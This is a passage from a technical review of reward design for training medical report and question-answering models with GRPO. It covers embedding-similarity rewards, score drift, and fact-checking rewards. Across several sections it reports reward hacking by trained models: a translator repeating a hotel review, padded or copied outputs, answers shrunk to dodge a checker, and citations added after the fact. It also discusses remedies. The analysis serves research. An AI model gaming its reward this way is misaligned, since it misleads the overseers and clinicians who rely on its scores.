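Here s_k is the standard deviation of reward k within the group, s is the standard deviation of the total reward, and Z_k,i is reward k for draft i after subtracting its mean and dividing by s_k. The influence of a reward therefore depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation, so a reward with a large weight hardly affects the result if its standard deviation is tiny.

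The table shows an invented group of four drafts that word overlap and cosine similarity rank in opposite orders. Each measure has a weight of 0.4, as in ARMed, and all four drafts have the correct format.

| Draft | Word overlap | Cosine | Total | Stretched cosine | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
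| D | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

With the raw cosine, the totals follow word overlap and draft A scores highest. Stretching the cosine completely reverses the order, though it would have changed nothing if the cosine had been the only reward. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into computer programs, also warns about adding rewards with different variances.

But stretching the cosine linearly has the same effect as increasing its weight, in this example from 0.4 to about 13. ARMed's reshaping made the standard deviation of the cosine about 2.5 times as large, so raising the weight of the raw semantic reward from 0.4 to 1.0 might have achieved much the same thing. The ablation doesn't include this simpler alternative. Giving the cosine more influence helps only if it ranks the drafts better than the rewards it displaces.

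MRG-R1's margin can also shift the balance between clinical content and format. Suppose one draft has the correct format and a label cosine of 0.6, while another has a broken format and a cosine of 0.8. Without a margin, their totals are 0.70 and 0.60, so the well-formatted draft wins. With a margin of 0.5, the totals are 0.40 and 0.45, so the more accurate draft wins. This benefit disappears once every draft has the correct format.

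Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them. In their example of two drafts and two yes-or-no rewards, if one draft earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Separate normalisation doubles the advantage when it earns both. In mathematics training, this raised accuracy on a competition test by up to 6.3% over GRPO. The method also did better than GRPO on tool use and programming, but they did not test it on medical tasks.

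Normalising each reward separately would keep a cosine reward with a narrow range from having too little effect beside the other reward, without any threshold or curve. It would also give the cosine its full influence in groups where the drafts differ only in phrasing. In the invented group above, the two rewards would cancel and every advantage would be zero.

*GDPO* also tested how to give one reward priority over another. Increasing the priority reward's weight often failed when the other reward was much easier to earn, because the model kept optimizing the easier one. Counting the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold worked better. In Tziakouri and Menolascina's reward for clinical reasoning, similarity to the guidelines likewise counts only if the final answer is correct. With this kind of threshold, the cosine doesn't need to separate right answers from wrong ones.

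### What clipping and curving change

GRPO can't cancel a nonlinear transformation of the scores. MRG-R1's margin is nonlinear because it sets every score below m to zero. The table shows the effect on four drafts with the same format score, again assuming a margin of 0.5.

| Label cosine | Advantage without margin | Reward with margin | Advantage with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.18 | 0.8 | +1.68 |
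| 0.6 | +0.43 | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | 0.0 | −0.76 |
| −0.2 | −1.55 | 0.0 | −0.76 |

With the margin, training concentrates its encouragement on the best draft and now discourages the one that scored 0.6. It also discourages the two worst drafts equally, although one is only weak and the other has a negative cosine, which means that it contradicts the radiologist more than it agrees.

If all four cosines are above the margin, the margin doesn't change the advantages, because the formula is a straight line there. If all four are below it, every advantage is zero. A high margin could therefore leave the model with little to learn from early in training, when most drafts are poor, and would have less effect as the drafts improved.

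ARMed's curve bends the scores instead. The next table assumes a threshold of 0.90 and treats the cosine as the only reward.

| Cosine | Advantage before | Reshaped reward | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +1.31 | 0.99 | +1.13 |
| 0.92 | +0.53 | 0.88 | +0.83 |
| 0.88 | −0.53 | 0.31 | −0.72 |
| 0.85 | −1.31 | 0.12 | −1.24 |

The rewards differ greatly from the raw cosines, but the advantages change only modestly. Mainly, the two drafts above the threshold move closer together, as do the two below it, so the reward becomes more like a pass or fail.

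The curve spreads out scores near the threshold by compressing those well above it, where the most convincing errors are. A cosine of 0.96, for example, gets a reward of 0.998. The reversed study-drug instruction in Frias's tests also scored 0.96, though with a different encoder. If ARMed's encoder gave a reversed answer the same score, the curve would shrink the gap between that answer and a perfect one from 0.04 to 0.002. A difference that small would hardly matter once ARMed adds its other rewards.

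Liu and colleagues point out that their curve preserves the ranking of the raw scores, and they connect this with policy invariance, the principle that certain changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. However, the curve can still change which behaviour gets the higher average reward. Suppose one model's answers always score 0.92, while another's score 0.85 half the time and 1.00 the other half. The second model has the higher average cosine, at 0.925, but after reshaping it averages only 0.56, while the first averages 0.88. The reshaped reward therefore changes what the model learns to do by favouring reliable answers, which may be sensible in medicine.

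Like Tacheny's conversion curves, neither the margin nor the S-shaped curve can correct an encoder that ranks two drafts in the wrong order.

### Amplified noise

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also magnifies trivial differences between answers. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gives an extreme case in which seven of eight answers have the same reward and the eighth has a slightly higher one. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as if the eighth were correct and the others wrong.

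*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as the sum of true quality and noise. Suppose phrasing adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to every cosine. Noise then accounts for about 8% of the variance in rewards in a group of drafts whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, and 90% in a group where that figure is only 0.01. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so both groups get advantages of the same overall size. Without this division, the typical advantage in the second group would be about a third of that in the first.

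The same paper tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with a learned reward whose scores were dense and noisy. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, from 57.0% to 61.2%. Removing it made little difference for mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong. A cosine reward is much more like the learned reward than the right-or-wrong marking.

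*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's updates, and this bound rises as the variance of the rewards falls. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that when the rewards were tightly clustered, training was more stable without dividing by their standard deviation.

The effect isn't universal. In simulated control tasks, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that average scores with and without the division differed by at most 0.003 in all but one setting. In two of the tasks, the standard deviation rarely differed between groups by more than a factor of three, so dividing by it scaled most groups by similar amounts. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report how much it varies between groups with a medical cosine reward, which remains an open question. Removing the division can also cause problems when there are several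 rewards. When the *GDPO* team removed it in tool-use training, the model learned to make correct calls but never reliably learned the format.

Treating the effect of phrasing as random noise probably understates the problem for embeddings. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of updates, because they raise the scores of one kind of draft in one group and another kind in the next. An encoder always gives the same text the same vector, so if its embeddings give a certain phrasing higher similarity scores, they may do so in group after group, pushing the model in the same direction with every update.

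## How training on a similarity score drifts from its target

If an encoder favours certain phrasing in group after group, training can raise the score without improving the reports. The harm depends on how large the encoder's errors can get and how strongly training selects for them.

### Quality plus error

A draft's score can be written as S = Q + E, where Q is its clinical quality and E is everything else that affects the score, such as phrasing. Suppose Q and E are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Among drafts with the same score S, the average quality is

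S × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)) = S/2

The best-scoring of four drafts typically scores 1.46 points above the average draft, of which 0.73 is quality and 0.73 is error. The gain in score is twice the gain in quality, but a higher score still means a better draft on average. If the drafts differ less in quality, with a variance of 0.25, only a fifth of the gain in score is quality.

This changes if a few outputs have very large errors. Suppose one draft in 10,000 is a nonsense sentence with a quality of −3 and an error of +20, so it scores 17. The table shows the result of selecting the highest-scoring draft.

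| Drafts to choose from | Score, bell curves only | Quality | Score, with the nonsense sentence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.68 | 1.73 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 12.75 | −0.89 |

With the nonsense sentence in the mix, quality first rises and then falls below the starting point, while the score keeps climbing.

Selecting from a fixed pool by score goes wrong only if the pool happens to contain a nonsense sentence that scores high. Training is worse, because each time the model samples such a sentence, the update makes it more likely. GRPO reinforces rare successes especially strongly. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that if every answer is simply right or wrong, the advantage of a right answer is √(wrong answers / right answers). In a group of eight, four right answers get an advantage of 1 each, while a single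 right answer gets √7, or about 2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group that size. A nonsense sentence that scores far above seven ordinary drafts gets almost as much.

A rise in score without a rise in quality can also be harmless. If a hospital's radiologists write "the lungs are clear" and the model learns to write this instead of "no focal lung abnormality", its cosine similarity may rise even though it reports the same findings. The formula above counts this gain as error, but no patient is worse off, and the gain stops once the model has learned the style. However, readers may mistake it for clinical progress. Researchers could estimate how much of the gain comes from style by taking reports the model wrote before this training, rewriting them in the reference style without changing the findings, and measuring how far the score rises.

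### The hotel review

The best-documented case of a score failing under training is in machine translation. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained small translation models in the usual way, each on between 1.3 and 4.3 million translated sentences, then fine-tuned each model to raise a single metric. During fine-tuning, the model proposed 12 translations of each sentence, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The team also tracked metrics not used in the fine-tuning.

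BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text. The table shows how the metrics had changed in English-to-German translation when the training metric peaked.

| Metric used for training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
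| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15.0% | −435% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −80% | −574% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the score became negative.

The model trained on BLEURT had stopped translating. Given 3,003 different test sentences, it produced the same German hotel review praising the location and helpful staff 689 times. A version that differed by one capital letter appeared another 386 times, so the two made up 36% of the output. BLEURT scored the review at 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

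Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation data, which made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias. When trained on BARTScore, the model failed differently, often translating German into English as nothing but "Mallorca!" over and over.

In the COMET run, BLEU fell by 15%, but UniTE, which, like COMET, judges meaning, rose by 11%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model moved towards translations that were close in meaning to the reference but used different words.

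Training on BLEURT lowered BLEU by 97% for translation from English to Chinese and by 51% from English to Finnish, but by only 1% to 7% in the three directions into English. A reward that works for one kind of text may therefore fail for another.

Training on BERTScore was stable in all six translation directions, with BLEU changing by between −1.8% and +0.7%. This is encouraging for BERTScore's cosine matching, but these runs involved little optimisation, since BERTScore never rose by more than 0.9% and peaked within 50 to 300 training steps. BLEURT, by contrast, kept rising for 5,750 steps in the English-to-German run. Across all the metrics and languages, eight of the 42 runs lost over half their BLEU, and they were the same eight that took more than 1,000 steps to peak.

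Long training may have given these models time to find an exploit, meaning an output that scores highly without being good. Or they may have found the exploit first, and it kept the score rising for longer. Either way, the models in the BERTScore runs found no exploit close to where they started, but BERTScore may still have one.

Cosine similarity should also resist this failure because of how it is computed. BLEURT's network can output a high score whatever the reference is, but a cosine reaches 1 only if the two vectors point in the same direction, so no single sentence can score perfectly against every reference.

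But a single sentence can still score fairly well if the encoder's vectors share a large component. Suppose again that every vector has a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, so that unrelated texts score 0.90. A text whose vector was only the shared part would score 3/√10, or 0.95, against every reference. A real attempt would score lower than that if the cosine between its individual part and the reference's was below 0.49. A bland, typical report is the equivalent of the hotel review for such an encoder.

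### Generic, padded and copied text

An experiment with medical abstracts fits this prediction. In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write artificial abstracts that could stand in for private ones. The reward was the average embedding similarity between a generated abstract and all the real ones, but it was zero if GPT-4o judged that the abstract didn't follow its prompt or if the length was wrong. They then trained two small language models on the artificial abstracts and measured how well these models predicted the next token in real ones.

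| Abstracts | Average similarity to real abstracts | GPT-2 accuracy | Small BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.44 | 33.04% | 16.88% |
| Trained with the gate | 0.47 | 38.31% | 17.46% |
| Trained without the gate | 0.56 | 36.85% | 16.31% |

Removing the gate raised similarity but made the abstracts less useful. With the small BERT model, they were slightly less useful than those from before training. The real abstracts had an average similarity of 0.54 to each other, so the ungated model's abstracts were more typical of the collection than the real ones. This suggests that the model's text was generic, although the comparison covers one dataset and doesn't show when during training the usefulness fell. A reward averaged over a whole collection also favours generic text more directly than a comparison with one reference does.

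In medical question answering, the closest example to template answers is ARMed's repetition of previously rewarded answers. Its reward also included word overlap, so the embeddings may not be the cause. Nicolson and colleagues also saw repetition in some CXR-BERT runs, and they think it lowered those models' BERTScores.

Rewarding a model only for coverage can cause padding. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for covering the points in human critiques. The model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised the reward but lowered its benchmark results. The paper then switched to an F1 score, which also penalises unmatched critiques. This worked for a while, but later in training the model began repeating identical critiques, and the similarity reward rose unreasonably while the reward for the final judgement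 fell.

The same padding could raise Tziakouri and Menolascina's reward, and the same repetition could raise the Chamfer reward. In the critique experiment, a prompted language model compared the critiques, so a better encoder wouldn't necessarily prevent padding. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a similar problem with a reward for naming emotions. The reward didn't penalize synonyms, and each extra word gave the model another chance to match, so it produced long lists until the researchers added a length penalty.

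### Copying and GRPO

In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether GRPO is unusually sensitive to mistaken rewards. They trained a small model at LinkedIn to turn a member's profile into a short job-search query. The reward came from a language-model judge, not from embeddings, and the judge sometimes gave high scores to text copied from the profile. In one run, they added a rule that gave the lowest reward to any query containing six consecutive words or a date range from the profile.

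The table shows the change in score relative to the model before reinforcement learning. The independent judge was a larger model from another family and used stricter criteria.

| Training method | Training judge | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.09 | −0.04 |
| GRPO with the copying rule | +0.27 | +0.11 |
| RLOO | +0.24 | +0.09 |
| REINFORCE++ | +0.24 | +0.11 |

RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other drafts in the group from each draft's reward. With four drafts, the result is 4/3 of the difference that GRPO calculates, so the methods differ mainly in that GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. RLOO and REINFORCE++ did well without the rule, and neither led to copying. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division amplified the judge's occasional mistakes.

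That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because it included no GRPO run without the division and no runs of the other methods with the rule. GRPO's queries also averaged 17 characters with and without the rule, compared with 106 in a separate run with a cruder judge, where copying was rampant. The GRPO model without the rule therefore can't have been copying long passages often, and rare copying doesn't obviously explain such a low score.

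*Pref-GRPO* (2025) provides some support from image generation. In training on one learned score, the reward kept rising while image quality began to collapse at around step 160. Quality began to collapse later with another score whose values varied more within each group, as expected if GRPO was magnifying tiny differences. Cosine rewards often vary little within a group too, but neither study tested them.

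### Collapse, and a run without drift

In other runs that collapse, the reward itself falls. In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) trained a model to write chest X-ray reports with BLEU as the reward. When they removed the penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model, the reward dropped towards zero early in training. *Med-U1* (2025) also describes a collapse on open-ended medical tasks with a BLEU reward. It began once the model stopped finding higher-scoring answers. An exploit would have raised the reward, so a falling reward points to unstable training.

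With stable training, the BLEU reward in *REVA-PO* also improved clinical scores. RadGraph F1 rose from 0.220 to 0.246, and an F1 based on labels like CheXbert's rose from 0.474 to 0.506. In the MRG-R1 experiments, a word-overlap reward cut CheXbert F1 by a third on the same collection of reports. One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues had already fine-tuned their model on radiology reports, so it started from reasonable drafts.

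The best evidence that an embedding reward need not cause drift comes from *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* by Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on chest X-ray reports with GRPO and compared four rewards, including GLEU, which measures word overlap.

| Reward | BERTScore | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
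|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| BERTScore | 61.6 | 56.5 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 59.2 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadCliQ | 59.2 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| RadGraph F1 | 48.8 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

Training with the BERTScore reward improved every metric without making the reports longer. Training with RadGraph F1, which compares clinical facts, cut the reports to less than half their length and lowered every score in the table except RadGraph F1 itself, which barely rose. The model may have learned to mention only a few safe findings.

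The run with the BERTScore reward lasted only 300 steps, but each step used 512 prompts with eight drafts per prompt, so the model wrote about 1.2 million reports. An exploit with a starting probability of one in 10,000 per report would have appeared more than 100 times. The result is therefore evidence against common exploits of BERTScore, at least for a model that already writes good reports. It is weaker evidence about small clinical errors, because GREEN, which was not part of the reward, agreed only weakly with radiologists about significant errors on RadEval.

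### Testing with the instrument that trained the model

A test can't detect drift if it scores reports with the same tool as the reward. In MRG-R1, CheXbert's labels are used to calculate both the clinical reward and every reported test score. Testing on new patients can show whether the model has memorised its training reports, but not whether it has learned to exploit CheXbert's mistakes. If CheXbert wrongly labels a certain phrase as fluid around the lung, a model that learns to use the phrase gains reward, and the test also counts the phrase as a correct finding.

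Wang and colleagues observe that the model's remaining errors are concentrated where the 14 labels give little or no information, such as highly localised findings and incomplete descriptions of tubes and other devices. A test based on those labels also misses most of these errors.

ARMed's test score is a mixture of the four measures in its reward. The first version of the paper, by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Breaking Reward Collapse*, gives the formula:

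test score = 0.25 × BLEU + 0.25 × ROUGE + 0.10 × BERTScore + 0.40 × cosine

Suppose the reference answer is "left pleural effusion" and the model answers "right pleural effusion". Two of the three words match, so the single-word versions of BLEU and ROUGE are both 0.67. If BERTScore is 0.98 and the cosine is 0.90, the test score is 0.79. The content part of the reward is also 0.79 when scaled to a maximum of 1, before ARMed reshapes it. When the reward penalizes an error too lightly, the test does too, to almost the same degree.

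The two test sets scored by accuracy are a fairer check. The table shows results on the three test sets that differ from the training data.

| Test set | Measure | Original model | Fine-tuned on reference answers | Full ARMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | Mixed score | 36.57 | 57.35 | 57.77 |
| PMC-VQA | Accuracy | 45.70 | 46.80 | 48.75 |
| MedXpertQA | Accuracy | 11.60 | 18.35 | 22.30 |

The mixed score rose by 21 points, while accuracy rose by 3 and 11 points. The test sets differ in difficulty, so circularity may not explain the whole gap. Ordinary fine-tuning, which never used the reward, achieved almost all of the gain on VQA-Med, so most of that gain can't come from exploiting the reward. The model probably learned to answer as briefly as the references do and also gained some medical knowledge.

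### What the remedies achieve

The usual safeguard is a **KL penalty**, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, the ideal model gives each output its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

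Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in 10,000. All other outputs have the same reward, and the exploit's is 0.5 higher. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, training multiplies the exploit's odds by e⁵, or about 148, and its probability reaches 1.5%. With β at 0.05, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability reaches 69%. A strong enough penalty keeps the exploit rare, but it limits real improvements in the same way.

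Xu and colleagues found this trade-off in preliminary experiments on artificial abstracts. A larger KL penalty didn't fix the exploitation and made it harder for the model to learn to write like the private texts. The collapse that Guo and colleagues saw shows that some penalty can be necessary for stable training, but that is a separate benefit from preventing exploitation. Yan and colleagues had more success with a related method, mixing the BLEURT objective with ordinary training on human translations. When the ordinary training made up 40% to 60% of the total, the other metrics stopped falling.

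**Early stopping** works only if the stopping point is based on something other than the reward. Yan and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored highest on its training metric, and for English to German with BLEURT, that version wrote hotel reviews. Guo and colleagues instead periodically reset the model to the version with the best validation score, which included RadGraph F1 as well as word overlap. Without these resets, training collapsed at around 6,000 steps. The resets raised the label-based F1, which was in neither the reward nor the validation score, from 0.481 to 0.506.

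**Mixing metrics** helps to the extent that their errors differ. In the bell-curve example, quality accounts for half of any gain in a single score. That share rises to two thirds if the reward averages two scores with independent errors, but only to 53% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Two encoders trained on similar medical text may well share many of their errors.

In Yan and colleagues' experiments, adding BERTScore to BLEURT eliminated the repeated hotel reviews and raised COMET and UniTE scores. BERTScore didn't overrate the hotel-review sentence as BLEURT did, although both metrics were built on BERT. The gate in the abstract experiment and the copying rule at LinkedIn apply the same idea more narrowly, since each blocks a failure that the researchers anticipated.

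A **held-out metric** can reveal drift that the reward does not show. At LinkedIn, plain GRPO raised the model's score from the training judge but slightly lowered its score from the independent judge. Even for GRPO with the copying rule, the gain was 2.4 times as large on the training judge as on the independent judge, though the judges' different criteria account for some of this difference. A held-out metric loses its value if researchers keep using it to choose models, because they then select for its errors too. It also needs to work differently from the reward, so a second cosine score would be a poor check on a cosine reward.

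**Clinician review** is the most direct check but has the least evidence behind it, because the studies of medical reports and answers described here relied on automatic metrics. If 1% of reports contain an exploit, a random sample of 50 has only a 39% chance of including one. Reviewers are more likely to find it among the reports whose scores rose most during training. They should compare the versions from before and after training, without knowing which is which, to tell a change in style from a change in the findings.

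Software can check for the crudest failures before anyone reads a report, by counting repeated outputs and tracking their length. Counting duplicates would have revealed the hotel review immediately.

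## Rewards that check facts instead of similarity

Suppose a radiologist's report contains "small pneumothorax" and a model's draft contains "no pneumothorax". A sentence encoder may still give the two texts a high cosine similarity. Other rewards compare the claims in the texts.

| Type of check | How it works | Result for "no pneumothorax" |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Labels a claim as supported, contradicted or neutral, given another text | Contradicted |
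| Extraction | Lists the findings in each report and whether each is present | Present in one, absent in the other |
| Language-model judge | Reads both reports and scores the draft | A low score, if the judge notices |
| Rubric | Applies a list of criteria written for the case | Fails "reports the pneumothorax" |

All four can catch this error, but each makes errors of its own, and training tends to find them.

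### Entailment models

An entailment model processes both texts together, so it can compare "no" with "small" directly, whereas a sentence encoder turns each text into a vector separately. Entailment also has a direction, unlike cosine similarity. "Small left pneumothorax" entails "pneumothorax", but the label in the reverse direction is neutral.

These models don't transfer well between kinds of medical text. Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, trained one on MedNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on hospital notes. It labelled 80.9% of MedNLI's test pairs correctly but only 53.3% of pairs from radiology reports. Adding 6,000 radiology pairs, labelled automatically with simple rules, raised its accuracy on radiology pairs to 77.8%, so a reward based on the improved model would still be wrong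 on more than one pair in five.

### Four checkers in one reward

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, tested how the choice of entailment checker affects training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to search medical texts and answer questions. The checker splits each answer into claims and compares them with the passages the model retrieved. The reward is

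reward = base × (1 + φ) + format penalty

The base rewards word overlap with a reference answer and, to a small degree, length. φ is the average of the claims' scores. A supported claim scores the checker's confidence, a neutral claim scores 0, and a contradicted claim scores −1.5 times the confidence. If an answer has one supported claim (confidence 0.9), one neutral claim and one contradicted claim (confidence 0.8), φ is (0.9 + 0 − 1.2)/3 = −0.1, which reduces the base by a tenth.

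Only the checker changed, while the model, the search tool and the reward weights stayed the same. BERTScore, which compares the answers with references written by physicians, was 0.538 before training.

| Checker | Method | Claims supported | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron | Probabilities that a medical language model gives each label | 0% | 0.599 |
| PubMedBERT | Classifier trained on MedNLI | 54.0% | 0.600 |
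| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini extracts the claims, Meditron labels them | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Extracts and labels the claims | 86.1% | 0.591 |

Meditron labelled at least 97% of claims neutral, although it does well on ordinary entailment tests. As a result, φ was close to zero for almost every draft, and the checker had almost no effect on the advantages. This happened partly because the software cut the retrieved passages to 256 tokens, which often left only a sentence or two of evidence. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the support rate from 0% to 35.7%.

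Training with GPT-4o-mini led to a series of shortcuts. The average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances of a contradiction. A penalty for very short answers raised the average to 216, but the model then answered 98% of questions without searching. A bonus for searching fixed that, but the answers shrank again, to 141 characters. When Ji and colleagues limited the number of turns, 64% of the answers were in Chinese, which the checker's English prompt was not designed for. Telling the model to answer in English stopped this.

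The first shortcut is possible because φ is an average, so a response with one safe claim can score as high as one with ten well-supported claims. φ measures precision but not recall, while Tziakouri and Menolascina's sentence-matching reward does the opposite.

Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains a better model than a strong one, but the evidence is weak. They trained each set-up once, and BERTScores of 0.600 and 0.591 are too close to tell apart. In another run, the model received a checker's feedback but the reward did not include it, which should be almost the same as using a checker that labels everything neutral. That run scored 0.576, compared with 0.599 for Meditron, so differences of about 0.02 may mean little. The PubMedBERT checker also produced a support rate of 85.3% with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, without leading to the same series of shortcuts.

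The support rates are also hard to compare. According to the paper's limitations section, GPT-4o-mini computed them, which would favour the model trained on its verdicts. It rated 80.1% of the claims from the Meditron run as supported. If it also scored the PubMedBERT run, then the run whose checker contributed nothing produced better-supported answers than the run whose checker worked.

A checker's accuracy on a standard test doesn't show how it will behave as a reward, so researchers should inspect its output on drafts from the model they plan to train before training begins. Running the checker takes little time, since the PubMedBERT version typically returns results in under 50 milliseconds.

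### When an entailment reward works

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) got much clearer results from an entailment reward. They trained a Qwen model of the same size to answer medical exam questions and list cited evidence for each answer. When they rewarded only the correctness of the answer, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation, or with citations that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and attach citations afterwards.

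They then gave credit for a correct answer only if an entailment model gave every claim a score above 0.7 for how well its cited passages supported it. Unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. When they removed this condition but still rewarded support separately, unsupported claims rose to 12.8%.

GPT-5.5 counted the unsupported claims, so the evaluation didn't rely on the checker used in training. Two physicians reviewed 300 claims from the two models and found a similar gap, with rates of 29.9% and 5.2%. Replacing the entailment model with either of two others changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Exam answers are easy to mark, so the entailment model had a narrower role here than in Ji and colleagues' study. Training took about 55 hours on eight A100 GPUs, while each of Ji and colleagues' runs took about two hours on two H100s.

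An entailment check against retrieved passages may miss misleading emphasis or an omitted caveat, as Chen and colleagues note. It can also pass a claim that follows from a guideline but doesn't apply to the patient.

### Extracting findings

An extraction reward turns each report into a list of facts and compares the lists. CheXbert and RadGraph both record whether a finding is present or absent, so they can distinguish "small pneumothorax" from "no pneumothorax". A cruder extractor would count the shared word "pneumothorax" as a match. The simpler of Miura and colleagues' two rewards had this problem, giving credit for "pleural" and "effusion" when the draft described fluid around the left lung and the radiologist had ruled it out. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* later introduced a reward based on RadGraph.

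*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) adds a RadGraph reward to its CheXbert reward because CheXbert's labels cover a fixed set of observations. The RadGraph reward averages three versions of RadGraph, and the strictest version also compares the relations between entities.

RadGraph can't simply replace the labels, though. *EditGRPO* (2025) trained a model on the small IU X-Ray collection with RadGraph and RaTEScore, another metric that focuses on medical entities. CheXbert F1, averaged over the 14 observations, fell from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding a CheXbert reward raised it to 6.1%. Much of this recovery is expected, because the added reward and the test both used CheXbert's labels.

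Models can also exploit the extractor. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a draft that strings together common clinical terms and makes little sense gets a higher RadGraph F1 than a readable one. In Gundersen and colleagues' experiment, the same reward led to very short reports instead.

An extraction reward does not measure writing quality either. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compared three ways to address this.

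| Reward | Clinical F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical F1 only | 0.514 | 0.046 |
| Clinical F1 and BLEU together | 0.510 | 0.081 |
| Clinical F1 first, BLEU added later | 0.516 | 0.097 |

The paper attributes the drop from 0.514 to 0.510 to a conflict between accuracy and style, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The table suggests that a model can learn the radiologists' style without losing accuracy.

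A language model can extract findings without a fixed list. *RadAgent* (2026), a system for chest CT, uses a language model to list the abnormal findings in both reports, and calculates an F1 from the full and partial matches. It adds this to the F1 from an ordinary label classifier. Using a language model covers rare findings, but its mistakes become part of the reward.

### Language models as judges

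A judge can assess any finding, and its scores agree with radiologists' error counts much better than embedding scores do. But its scores depend on the criteria in its prompt. In *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation*, Zhao, Xia and Li (2026) used GPT-3.5 to give each draft a single score from 0 to 1 for how consistent it was with its reference in "meaning and writing style". A draft with the wrong finding can therefore still score above 0 for matching the reference's style. They combined this score with an F1 score for disease labels, which would at least penalise a missed pneumothorax.

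The quality of the judge matters too, as HiMed-RL shows. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond N-grams*, designed this system to train a 3-billion-parameter model on radiology reports with GRPO. It combines three levels of reward:

- **Words:** BLEU against the radiologist's report.
- **Concepts:** two further overlap scores, ROUGE-L and METEOR, plus a capped bonus for using terms from a list of medical keywords.
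- **Meaning:** a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scores the report's accuracy, relevance and completeness, each from 0 to 1.

The keyword bonus doesn't depend on the reference. If "pneumothorax" is on the list, "no pneumothorax" earns the same bonus as "small pneumothorax", and only the judge can penalize the wrong one.

At the start of training, the word and concept rewards have all the weight, and the judge's share then grows steadily to 90% at step 9,000. Early in training, the model wrote a report that described diffuse opacities in the lungs and also called the lungs clear. Wang and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the model piling up medical terms to increase the simpler rewards. Their example from later in training is coherent.

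Adding the judge raised ROUGE-L on MIMIC-CXR from 0.258 to 0.271. But ROUGE-L measures word overlap and is part of the concept reward, so it can't show whether the judge reduced contradictions. There is slightly better evidence for the changing weights, which raised RaTEScore from 0.525 with fixed, equal weights to 0.544. On another collection, CheXpert, three smaller judges lowered ROUGE-L from 0.138 to between 0.133 and 0.135, while the 30-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.157.

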